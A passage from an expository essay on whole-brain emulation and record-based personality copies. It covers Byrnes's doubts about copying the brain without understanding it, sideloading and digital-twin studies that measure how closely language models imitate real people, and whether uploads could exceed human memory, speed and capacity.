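Researchers took decades to reproduce the same pulses in a model of the individual cells. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked the cells, so no one knew how they kept time with one another. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng finally reproduced the pulses in a 2008 computer model, in which the cells release oxytocin and other signaling chemicals from their dendrites, which textbooks treat as inputs. These chemicals spread to neighboring cells without crossing a synapse. The researchers had cells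 that were unusually easy to study, and they knew exactly what they were trying to explain, whereas a team emulating a whole brain would encounter many circuits whose function it did not know.

Hanson could reply that the researchers lacked knowledge of cells, which his plan already requires. Once they knew what the dendrites released, their model produced the pulses. But they knew their earlier models were incomplete only because those models didn't produce pulses, and they knew to look for pulses because they knew what the cells were for.

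In another example, an animal that eats something unfamiliar and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid that food. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), whom Byrnes cites, found two chemical changes in neurons of the insular cortex that seem to link the taste to the later sickness. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste; one fades after three hours and the other after eight. An experimenter who tests such a neuron and assumes that its response depends only on the last few seconds will get different results from the same stimulus, depending on what happened that morning, and won't be able to explain them.

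An upload might manage well without taste aversion. But Byrnes suspects that something similar makes it easier to recall an idea last thought about three hours ago than one last thought about yesterday. An upload without that ability might be a poor scientist. He remembers reading about a possible mechanism but could not find the paper, so this remains a guess.

He also questions whether copying the brain would mean working out fewer things than reverse engineering it. An emulator must characterize each kind of small part, such as each type of neuron, while a reverse engineer must understand each working component. Copying looks easier if there are far fewer kinds of part than components, as there would be if a few types of cell made up a great variety of circuits. But the thalamus, deep in the brain, contains "synaptic triads", in which three neurons meet instead of two and one of them sends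 signals out through its dendrites. If the brain is full of such oddities, there could be about as many kinds of part as components.

One strange synapse is weak evidence for that. Byrnes also argues that M is at most in the low thousands, because some 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the brain's design along with the rest of the body. Those genes also have to specify the types of cell, so a similar limit should apply to N, and the emulator's list is probably finite, though it may be long.

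Byrnes's main worry is that a modeler who doesn't know what a mechanism does can't judge whether leaving it out matters. For example, some researchers think that neurons store memories by changing which of their genes are active. Byrnes doubts that this is the main way people learn, but he also doubts that a modeler can safely ignore it. He writes that until the simulation matches the brain, "you just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it".

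### Fitting the unknown parts to recordings

Emulators have an answer, which is to let a computer find the missing rules. A commenter on Byrnes's post, who had joined a "Lo-Fi Uploading" group at a workshop on brain emulation, agreed that modeling all the low-level biology would be far too expensive. He proposed to skip it:

1. Fit a mouse and its surroundings with cameras and other sensors.
2. Build a detailed virtual copy of the laboratory and of the mouse's body.
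3. Train an artificial neural network to control the virtual body until it behaves as the real mouse does.
4. Train another network to predict the settings of the mouse-controlling network from brain scans.

Given a scan of a new mouse, the last network would produce a model of that mouse. The idea is that enough recordings of a system's inputs and outputs indirectly reveal its structure. The proposal needs almost no neuroscience, though the commenter thought some would help in choosing a good design for the network.

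A network trained on behavior alone is what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation, and it may fail as the remade console game did, by leaving out whatever nobody recorded. They favor keeping the neurons and fitting only their properties. In worms and larval zebrafish, researchers can collect a map with molecular labels and recordings of the cells' activity. They could train a model to predict what a cell does from its shape and molecules, then apply it to mammals whose cells they cannot record. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, which found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. That is encouraging, but a synapse's current strength does not reveal the rule by which it changes.

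Fitting can capture a mechanism only if the mechanism had some effect during the recordings, so it would help with some of Byrnes's examples more than others. A model fitted to recordings of oxytocin cells might reproduce their pulses even if nobody knew what their dendrites release. Taste aversion would be harder, because the recordings would have to run for many hours and include both a new food and nausea.

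Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap describes a memory test that uses an animal trained before the scan, and the result could favor either side. If a model built from the scan and general rules about cells shows the trained response and keeps learning normally for days, even though the team doesn't know how the animal stores memories, then copying can work without much understanding. The result would be much weaker evidence if the team had adjusted the model until that response appeared.

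Byrnes would have the better case if such models kept failing until someone worked out what a circuit was for, and modelers then quickly found what the model was missing. His case would also be stronger if each new brain region studied had new kinds of parts, because rules fitted in one region would not carry over to the next.

### Airplanes and birds

Tim Tyler expects engineers to build intelligent machines in their own way long before anyone can copy a brain, and he thinks few people will then care about copying one. In an undated essay, *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, he observes that engineers did not learn to fly by scanning birds. Birds proved that flight was possible, but propeller planes, jets and helicopters work quite differently. Water filters are not scanned kidneys either, and submarines don't look much like fish. Tyler does not object to using the brain for clues, though.

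Tyler also objects to the comparison with console emulators. Programmers write an emulator because most of the complexity is in the games rather than the console. He argues that in a brain most of the complexity comes from the small parts and the environment, while the large-scale structure mostly organizes itself, so the emulator would be the hard part to write. He overlooks that an adult brain already holds much of what the environment contributed. If a person's knowledge is stored in her synapses, a scan can copy it regardless of where it came from. Tyler's objection therefore holds only to the extent that the cells themselves are complicated, which is what Byrnes and Hanson disagree about.

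His economic argument is stronger. Whole-brain emulation earns nothing until it works, and then it yields a controller for one human-sized body. The organizations with the most money for intelligent machines, such as search companies and hedge funds, want something much bigger with superhuman abilities.

Partial knowledge of how the brain learns could be useful much sooner. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, another post from 2023, Byrnes argues that anyone who understands the brain well enough to make an upload also understands it well enough to make a brain-like AGI, and that somebody will make the AGI first. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he compares the knowledge needed for such an AGI to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which engineers can do without knowing what most of the individual connections represent.

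An upload needs more. Byrnes mentions several things that could delay it by years:

- The best way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may require a different format for memories, and translating a person's memories into it might damage them.
- Where knowledge is missing, the builder of an AGI can substitute an artificial component that does a similar job, but a copyist needs the real one.
- The scan may lack data that nobody knew was important.
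- An adult's brain has learned to control one particular body, and may adapt badly to another.

Today's leading AI came from machine learning and was only loosely inspired by brains, so Tyler's comparison has held up well in this respect. He also answered the claim that an emulation has the advantage of already being educated. He wrote that machines could learn at high speed from data on the internet, and language models have since done so. Their success is strong evidence that broadly capable machines don't require a copied brain.

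It is also evidence against part of the case for reverse engineering. Kurzweil expected brain scans to supply the principles for human-level AI, but engineers have made much progress without them. In 2023, Byrnes expected language models to level off before they could radically transform the world. According to *New version of Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a summary of his updated series, he still holds that they are not AGI and have large gaps in long-term planning and independent work. AI agents can now carry out much longer tasks than they could in 2023, which makes his position harder to defend.

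The success of language models doesn't show whether someone could copy a brain without understanding what its parts do, because a language model doesn't have to match any particular brain. These models do resemble the cortex as Byrnes describes it, though, in that their makers know the learning algorithm exactly but understand little of what the models have learned.

### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

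Some people who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone by default argue that emulation research might do harm if it leads to AI before it leads to uploads. Many of them would welcome a finished upload, which would start out with human values. But a project would first produce partial results, such as an accurate long-term model of a neuron, the learning rules of the cortex, or an emulated mouse. AI developers could take the mouse's cortex, enlarge it many times and train it for their own purposes. They would get some of the brain's abilities without the rest of a human character. An ambitious project is likely to stall after it has created this danger but before it has produced an upload.

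Fitting the unknown parts to data would make this worse, because the computer would choose whatever parts worked, whether or not they were human.

Byrnes says that people with a reverse-engineered upload could, for example, train a new one with ten times as many neurons in its cortex and replace its innate drives with a drive to maximize a company's share price. He would prefer an unreadable program that could run one smart, kind person and do nothing else, but he doesn't believe anyone can make one. He guesses that a period with uploads but no other brain-like AGI would last a couple of years at most.

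Some advocates of emulation present the transfer of ideas to other technology as an advantage. Schons describes emulations as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions so that people can use them elsewhere.

The reply is that neuroscience now contributes very little to AI. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* includes an estimate of how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research. Let T be the number of years until AGI, p the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, I the investment, and S the world's yearly spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Neuroscience then accounts for pT years of progress, and the investment makes up I/(ST) of the neuroscience:

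time saved = pT × I/(ST) = pI/S

The date of AGI cancels out because a later date leaves more progress for neuroscience to contribute to but also makes $100 million a smaller part of the total.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress due to neuroscience (p) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly spending (I/S) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time by which AGI comes sooner | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

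The value of p comes partly from a list of 20 important ideas in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's models. The memo credits neuroscience with a direct role in two of them, the neural network (1958) and the convolutional network used for images (1989). It finds a weak connection for five more and none for the other 13, which include the transformer, the design behind current language models. Spending provides a rough check. Companies and governments spend $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development and $2–4 billion on the relevant neuroscience. If neuroscience contributed much more than its share of this spending, AI companies would be making an enormous mistake by not funding it.

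The high figure for p also covers the possibility of a single great discovery in neuroscience. If each decade has a 20 percent chance of a discovery that brings AGI five years closer, the average gain is one year per decade, or 10 percent.

These are rough numbers that the author worked out with help from Anthropic's Claude model. They are not quite consistent, because the calculation of I/S uses yearly spending of $1–2 billion instead of $2–4 billion, which would cut the answer roughly in half.

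A more serious problem is that the formula treats money for emulation as if it paid for average neuroscience. People who fear emulation research are worried about a project that comes close to succeeding, which would have revealed much more about how the brain computes than neuroscience has so far. They can accept that neuroscience has contributed little to AI but argue that neuroscientists have not yet found the brain's important algorithms. The estimate is a good reason not to worry about a modest grant, but a much weaker reason not to worry about a project costing tens of billions of dollars.

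Investors are now betting that AI developers can still learn from the brain. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish wants to build brain-inspired models that use much less power than large language models. If it finds something in the brain that other developers hurry to adopt, the fear of emulation research will look better founded. If it spends the money and ends up with conventional machine learning, the memo's low estimate will look about right.

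Mapping brains may be safer than the rest of the work. Byrnes expects a connectome to reveal little about how the cortex learns, because it mostly records the results of learning. He thinks it would reveal far more about the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain hundreds of specialized circuits, including some behind human social instincts. He wants scientists to understand those circuits before they understand the cortex, so that whoever builds a brain-like AGI will know how to make it compassionate.

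Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. Scientists have so far mapped cubic-millimeter pieces of cortex, which don't include the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behavior. They argue that maps of those structures could help AI developers design better reward functions, which score an AI's behavior during training. Someone who opposes a full emulation project as too dangerous could therefore still want to fund the brain maps.

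## Copying a personality from a person's records

Reconstructing a person from records avoids the brain scan and most of the neuroscience. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge (2006) suspects that brain scanning will transfer no personalities until the technology is fully mature, because nobody may be able to tell what one connection means without modeling all the others. In his view, a behavioral record can instead start out crude and improve. Recording can also begin before anyone has a program to use the results, which matters to people who expect to die soon.

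### Questionnaires and mindfiles

Bainbridge wrote much of the recording software himself, mostly as very long questionnaires. One uses 2,000 predictions about the year 2100, drawn from an online survey that about 20,000 people answered. The user rates each prediction twice, for how good it would be and how likely it is. Ten similar modules brought the total to 22,000 items and 44,000 ratings per person. Bainbridge was also developing a program in which people rate 4,000 standard events, and then 1,000 episodes from their own lives, for 20 emotions.

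Bainbridge advised people to record the core of a personality first, including its main traits, central beliefs and distinctive skills. In 2006 he believed that existing methods could already capture this core acceptably, at a price middle-class people could afford. He admitted that emulating a personality was much harder than recording one.

In *What is Mindware?*, Martine Rothblatt calls the store of a person's records a "mindfile" and the software that would think and feel as people do "mindware". The mindware's settings would be adjusted to fit the mindfile. She compares mindware to a police sketch artist, who picks a basic face and then alters it as witnesses supply details. The software would hold thousands of mock conversations, compare them with real ones from the mindfile, and stop when it could no longer improve the match.

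Rothblatt calculates that five personality traits, each scored from −100 to +100, give 201⁵ combinations, or about 328 billion. She takes this as a sign that mindware could find a very good fit for everyone. But it shows only that there are enough combinations to give each person a different one, and a feature can be unique to a person, like a fingerprint, without describing their character.

Ruben Novoa, a neuroradiologist who keeps a mindfile, estimates in the Terasem Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness (2025) that building a strong one takes about five years at twenty minutes a day. He concedes that "no true MindWare currently exists". In the same issue, Bainbridge argues that records of isolated individuals are not enough, because much of what is in a person's mind is shared with family and friends. He proposes linking their records, including their memories of the same events and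 their opinions of one another.

### How different people are

The writer Gwern Branwen offers a theoretical reason to expect records to be enough. In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, he imagines that someone has encoded an average human brain in a computer, and asks how much more information it would take to turn that brain into a particular person. If little is needed, diaries, emails and test results might supply it, even though a lifetime of typing contains far less data than a brain scan. He calls a copy made this way a "beta upload".

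Branwen thinks people are more alike, and more predictable, than they feel. In twin studies, genes account for about half of the variation in measured human traits. A few scores, such as IQ and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), predict a good deal about how someone's life goes. Almost every pair of traits is at least slightly correlated, so recorded facts give hints about unrecorded ones. He also finds it unnerving that he occasionally writes a long reply to an old post or email and then discovers he had already written one, sometimes in nearly the same words.

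Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The twin studies show how much genes matter, but the common genetic variants that cheap tests detect account for only about 15 percent of the variation. One study he cites used Facebook posts to predict 13 percent of the variation in IQ and 9 to 17 percent in the Big Five personality traits. Trait scores also don't contain a person's memories.

Large language models make his argument more plausible. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing is a rough stand-in for his average brain, at least in the language it produces. The records then need to supply only how one person differs from that average.

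### How people make these copies now

There are two main methods. The simpler is to put the records into the model's prompt, the text it reads before answering, with an instruction to reply as that person would. The other is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the records so that its internal settings change.

*Sideloading* describes a copy that Alexey Turchin made of himself in 2024 with the first method. He took the name "sideloading" from a novel by Greg Egan. Turchin ranked facts about himself by how well they predict his behavior, starting with facts such as his age, birthplace and native language. His main file of facts came to about 300,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A second file of about 800,000 tokens, mostly diaries from the previous 15 years, served as long-term memory. He then questioned the copy, corrected its mistakes by adding facts or rules,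 and questioned it again.

After about a month of work, he estimated that it correctly answered 70 percent of factual questions about his life but captured only 20 percent of his "vibe", meaning his style and personality. He put its capacity for "brilliant insights" near zero. These are his own judgments, though he also showed samples to two friends. The copy was more vulgar and aggressive than he is, which he blames on the model's stereotypes about men of his age and nationality.

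Turchin prefers prompts to fine-tuning because he can edit a text file in minutes and move it to a better model when one appears. Fine-tuning can still produce a convincing likeness. He cites a study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, who fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to answer as the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell Dennett's answers from the model's more often than by chance, but ordinary readers could not.

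In 2026 Turchin made a language-model copy of his friend Igor Kiriluk, a researcher who organized Moscow's first effective altruism (EA) meetup and died in 2022. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes how Turchin and others collected 4,000 pages of messages, articles and memories of Kiriluk. Kiriluk's mother gave permission and contributed material. One language model plans each reply, a second drafts it using the records, and the first edits the draft. Kiriluk's closest friend said the copy conveyed his style, slang and interests accurately. Other people disliked the project, mostly for religious or philosophical reasons. The copy often forgets things and keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished dissertation, and someone has to correct its errors every day.

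### Tests on a thousand people

Several research groups have tried to measure how closely a copy resembles the original person, because a friend's impression is hard to weigh. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large experiments, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and later updated it with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and a Big Five personality questionnaire. They then played five economic games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much to share with another. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, because people don't always give the same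 answer twice.

For each participant, the researchers gave the model some of the records, withheld the answers it had to predict, and told it to imitate that person.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error on personality traits (1–5 scale) | Average error in economic games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| The sample's most common or average answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
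| Model with demographics only | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Model with survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Model with both | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The experiment first became known for a score of 85 percent, which was the copies' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. This score makes the copies look better than they are, since giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 percent on the same scale in the updated figures. It is more informative to measure how far the records close the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and the person's own consistency. With both the interview and the survey, the model closes about two-thirds of that gap, a substantial gain that comes from information about the individual.

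The copies were nearly as accurate when the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each interview transcript, with survey accuracy falling only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Replacing the transcript with a list of facts, which removed the person's way of speaking, lowered accuracy by less than one point. These results fit Bainbridge's advice to record the core first. The model sometimes found an answer stated outright in the interview and sometimes inferred it, for example by guessing that a full-time student had no supervisor at work.

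A smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' records and their answers to the same questions did slightly better, reaching 75.2 percent. In the economic games, however, none of the prompted copies predicted what people would do with money clearly better than guessing the average choice for everyone, even with two hours of what people had said about themselves.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested copies on a much wider range of questions and got weaker results. Language models that imitate a particular person for research or business are usually called digital twins. The researchers built each twin from a person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then asked the same people and their twins the questions from 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes, such as whether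 they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

They scored the twins in two ways. "Closeness" measures how near a twin's answer is to its human's. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answers 6 when its human answered 5 scores 0.833. The correlation shows whether the twins differ from one another as their humans do, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

| Information about the person | Closeness | Correlation |
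|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with a language model answering | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers get a closeness of 0.629, so 0.748 is a modest score. Twins given hundreds of extra answers were not measurably closer to their humans than twins given only demographics. The extra answers did improve the correlation, which can rise even when closeness does not. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A model given only their backgrounds might answer 3 for both. A model given full records might answer 3 and 5, which is just as far off but puts the two people in the right order. The improved figure, about 0.2, is still a weak correlation, similar to the one between height and intelligence.

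Better models may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, an older model than Claude Opus 5.5, but they also tried Gemini 3 Pro and others without much improvement. The choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues got their good results on attitudes and traits, which people reveal when they talk about their lives, while most of the 164 outcomes concerned reactions to something specific and new. The economic games also asked people to act rather than describe themselves, and there the records predicted no better than a guess at the average.

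Peng and colleagues also found that full twins answered more like the model with no personal information than like the people they copied. Park and colleagues found the reverse on the General Social Survey when they supplied both the interview and the survey. Those copies agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with the model given no personal information 64 percent of the time. So a model given personal information can answer more like the person than like its default, at least on familiar subjects.

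*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) examines a related problem with personality tests. Most people score near the middle on most traits, so a model that guesses near the middle for everyone will have a low average error even if it has learned nothing about any individual. The study therefore looks separately at people with unusually low or high scores. In many of its tests, the models' guesses stayed close to what they would guess for people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

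Copies can also be tested in conversation, where the result depends on who judges it. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers and seven acquaintances of one person chose among that person's real replies and several imitations. The strangers preferred one of the imitations to the real replies, while the acquaintances chose the real replies most often. Twelve judges and one subject are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that a copy can seem human without seeming like the person it imitates. Rothblatt would call mindware finished when it passed Turing's test, which measures only whether a judge can tell a computer from a person. *Who are you?* (2026) instead proposes a "Personal Imitation Game", and first has ten groups of three people play it without a machine to see how well people recognize each other from text.

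### The invented memory

Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the diary-trained model's invented childhood memory to an information bottleneck, a general objection to record-based copies. A diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the state of its writer's brain, so many different brains could have written the same diary. The diary doesn't determine which of them the model should imitate, and the model may also go wrong in situations unlike any the diary describes.

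Rothblatt accepts this openly. Where data is missing, she says, mindware makes "reasoned guesses" and borrows from the person's culture. Language models do the same, often without any sign that they are guessing. Turchin's copy told readers that he had been thinking about the risks of AI since the 1990s, which was false. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared an autobiography written by a language model with the documented life of the real woman it described. For 96.7 percent of the days it covered, the model included scenes that her records did not support. Some of those scenes could still have happened, and a request for a first-person story invites invention. A builder could tell the copy to say when it has no record of something. It would then stop inventing, but it would also claim not to remember things that the person remembers well.

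Branwen replies that most of what the records leave out may not matter. He doubts that a childhood memory can be crucial to who someone is if they can't easily recall it, and he argues that an important experience will have left effects that the records do show. For example, if a person's parents abused them and left them unable to form romantic relationships, a copy needs the inability, which is plain from the person's life, but not the forgotten abuse. Similarly, he argues that a copy loses nothing by getting wrong the random variation in how a person answers questions from one day to the next, if that variation doesn't come from anything lasting in the person. People also have false memories of their own, and many supposed memories of early childhood are stories that relatives told.

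This is a good answer for memories that the person has also lost, but not for memories that the person still has and never wrote down, which can affect what they would say or do. Turchin says he would remember the name of his literature teacher only if someone asked him directly. The name predicts almost nothing about his behavior, so by his own ranking it belongs near the bottom, but an old classmate would notice if the copy got it wrong.

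The same is true of character. A woman who has never been in a serious emergency has left no record of how she would behave in one, though her brain may largely determine it. Branwen would have to say that her other traits predict it, and the economic games suggest that such predictions can be poor even in mild cases. Someone who mainly wants to preserve a person's opinions and manner can accept these losses more easily than someone who wants the person's memories. An invented memory is worse than a missing one because the copy may act on it.

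### Where the ability comes from

Rothblatt expected that mindware without a mindfile (a person's records) would think and feel as little as a newborn baby. Language models, by contrast, have their abilities before they receive any particular person's records, and the records only determine whom they imitate.

Turchin himself separates the "sideload", meaning the personality, from the AI that computes it, which "may know much more than the modeled person". When he asked his copy hard questions, it tended to drop the role and answer like an AI assistant, with knowledge he doesn't have. Peng and colleagues found the same thing in their twins, which tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people they modeled did not, and to choose the more rational option. The twins' records included each person's answers to 85 questions about cognitive ability, so giving a model evidence of someone's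 limits evidently does not make it share them.

We can infer from these experiments, although none tested it directly, that a copy could do a person's work better than the person while resembling them poorly. For example, a bookkeeper who is slow at arithmetic might leave behind thirty years of letters. A copy built from them might do the accounts faultlessly and still sound wrong to her sister. If the builder used the same letters with a stronger model, the copy would become a better bookkeeper.

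It is less clear whether a stronger model also makes a better likeness. Turchin tried a stronger version of Claude as the planner and editor for the copy of Kiriluk, and according to the project's summary it "killed Igor's voice". But Park and colleagues found that records corrected some of the distortions in group averages more fully with Claude Opus 5.5 than with the older GPT-4o.

A copy can also be less able than its original if the person could do something that the model can't. Turchin asks whether a recreated Einstein would produce new theories. Einstein's papers record the theories he finished, but may contain little about how he found them. Turchin adds that a good idea from a copy would show only that the idea was good, not that the original would have had that sort of idea. If a future model wrote brilliant physics in Einstein's style, the likely explanation would be that the model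 was good at physics. For the same reason, adding a person's records cannot turn a narrow system into an AGI, so the builder needs to start with a generally intelligent model.

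## Whether an upload would be limited to human ability

An upload's abilities come from the scanned brain, whereas a copy built from someone's letters gets its skill from a language model and may do accounts better than the person did. This is why the capacity argument is appealing for uploads. If a human brain has limited capacity and an upload copies one, it seems that the upload can be no more intelligent than a human.

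Nobody seems to have defended this argument at length. The most developed version is a short passage in the 2010 paper where Chalmers sets out his emulation argument. He asks which methods of making a human-level AI are "extendible", meaning that people could easily improve them to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably is. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing would not give people more intelligent children. Emulation has the same problem, because making an already accurate emulation more accurate will not make it smarter. He concludes that emulation alone is "not clearly a path" to an AI that surpasses the most intelligent human.

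The Lifeboat Foundation essay *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?*, also published under another title, gives a different reason for a limit. It argues that people who copy a brain without understanding it, which it calls "blind replication", cannot make significant changes because they can't predict how changing one part will affect the others. Hanson likewise wrote in 1994 that if scientists understood brains poorly, people might add a great deal on the outside but would stay basically the same inside.

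All three authors stop short of saying that uploads could never surpass people, so the full argument has to be reconstructed:

1. A faithful copy of a brain has the same abilities as the original.
2. The capacity of a human brain limits the original's abilities.
3. So the same limit applies to a faithful copy.
4. So no upload will ever be more able than a human.

Line 3 follows from the first two lines. Line 4 follows only if an upload always stays one faithful copy running at the original's speed with nothing added. A faithful copy of a ten-year-old's brain would have a ten-year-old's abilities when it first ran, but it would not have to stay at that level.

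A laptop emulating an old game console can run a game at four times its original speed, save the player's position at any moment, and run fifty copies side by side, none of which the console could do. But the emulator reproduces the game faithfully, so the computer-controlled opponents still use the same tactics. Whether an upload is limited to human capacity may therefore depend on whether "capacity" means memory, speed of thought, the number of minds at work, or the quality of thought.

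In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all.

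### Memory

A brain has a limited number of synapses, and each can store a limited amount of information. A faithful model of that brain would have the same capacity. People may use little of this capacity in a normal lifetime. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult retains only about a billion bits. But an upload could live much longer than a person, so it might use more of it.

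Hanson suggested in 1994 that uploads might go mad or become less and less able to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), which is about a society of emulated people, or "ems", he expects brains to become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so that within a few centuries of experience an em can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire.

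No human has lived for three centuries, so this is a guess based on other complex systems, such as software. Old programs become harder to change, and programmers who try to reorganize them have limited success. Hanson defended the comparison in an email debate with Rafal Smigrodzki, *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). Smigrodzki thought that an em could keep its most important memories and clear out the rest, because the brain consists of separable modules. His evidence was that a few hundred electrodes and some software can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord. Hanson replied that this one result doesn't show that brains are any more modular than most software. He is right that it is weak evidence, because engineers can pick up the signals that leave a brain region without knowing how to remove one memory from it while keeping the others intact.

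A simpler remedy for an upload that grows rigid with age is to keep backups. At age 300, it could hand its notes to a copy saved at age 50. The younger copy would not remember the intervening centuries, but it could read about them and would still learn easily. Human institutions outlast their members in roughly this way, except that the upload's successor would already have the same training and habits.

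External memory also helps. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark have argued that a person's tools can be part of their mind, and Chalmers suggests that a brain in a sophisticated enough environment could have capacities far beyond those of an unaided brain. But living people can also use notebooks, search engines and AI models, so tools may raise the limit for everyone without giving uploads an advantage. Uploads that run fast may even benefit less because, as Hanson points out, computers would seem slow to them. At 1,000 times human speed, a search that takes a tenth of a second would feel like a 100-second wait.

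Looking something up is also different from knowing it. A mathematician who has learned a theorem may notice that it applies to her problem, whereas one who could look it up must first suspect that such a theorem exists. External storage removes the limit on how much an upload can retrieve, but it does less to increase what comes to mind unprompted. That would probably require changing the brain model itself.

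### Speed of thought

The speed of an upload depends on the computer running it, whereas a living brain is limited by how fast its cells can work, which practice changes little. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom calls an emulation on fast hardware the simplest example of a speed superintelligence. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

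The Lifeboat Foundation essay gets its factor of a million by comparing how fast signals travel in electronic circuits and between neurons. This is a poor guide to how fast an upload would think, because a computer has to do many calculations to reproduce each signal. The essay also equates one hour with 250 years of experience and one week with 1,750 years, but a factor of a million gives about 114 years and 19,000 years. Some estimates of what real hardware could achieve are as low as five times human speed.

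Even a small speed advantage would matter. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, calculates that a mind only 10 percent faster than its rivals would gain more than a month on them every year. With equal skill and resources, it should outcompete them.

A defender of the capacity argument can reply that speed is different from intelligence. Chalmers himself treats the two as independent, so on his view a system that only becomes faster is no more intelligent than before. If someone could study a proof for a lifetime without understanding it, a faster copy of that person would also fail to understand it, but in less time.

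Many tasks have deadlines, so how well a mind does them depends on how fast it works. A chess program that has ten seconds per move plays better on a faster machine because it can examine more positions. An uploaded lawyer running at 10,000 times human speed would have almost a week to think during a one-minute pause in a cross-examination, and would surely ask better questions than the human she was copied from. Even at five times human speed, she would have five minutes, which would still help considerably. She would win more cases, though whether that makes her "more intelligent" depends partly on how the word is defined.

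Speed would help less with work that involves waiting. A sped-up biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow. Hanson notes that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues, and the first uploads would have colleagues who worked at human speed. He thinks running uploads much faster might not be worth the cost of the hardware until whole communities of them ran faster too.

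A faster em would also become inflexible sooner in calendar time. Hanson expects a typical em to run at about 1,000 times human speed. If an em becomes too rigid to compete after 300 years of experience, a typical one would reach that point in less than four months.

Some writers expect faster computers to speed up the research that makes computers faster still. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out this "speed explosion" in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a short version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that version, computer speed doubles after every two years of research, as experienced by researchers who run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would in theory be infinite.

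Physics rules out infinite speed, and practical obstacles would appear much sooner. One that Sotala mentions is the time it takes to build the computers. If each new generation of chips takes a year to manufacture, the fourth doubling will not arrive three months after the third, however fast the designers think. Hanson also calls it a myth that faster minds would greatly increase the rate of economic growth. He does expect an economy of emulations to double every few weeks, but mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines.

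### Copying the ablest people and putting them in teams

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* says uploads might become very powerful because they could think faster than people and be copied repeatedly. Neither advantage requires an upload to have a better mind than the person it came from.

Training a person takes two or three decades, and the training is lost when they die. An upload would need to be trained only once and could then be copied as often as hardware allowed. There would be no reason to copy average workers, so Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, who would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. Each copy would be within the human range, but the typical worker would be near the top of it.

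*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how to get more work out of the same person. People do much worse work when they are tired, bored or distracted, and none when they are asleep. An upload's owner could save its state regularly and find the saved state in which it was at its best. For each short task, the owner would run a fresh copy of that state and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer tasks, a copy would first study the material, and the owner would then save its new state and make further copies from that. Hanson estimates that such short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but points out that they would learn nothing lasting from their work.

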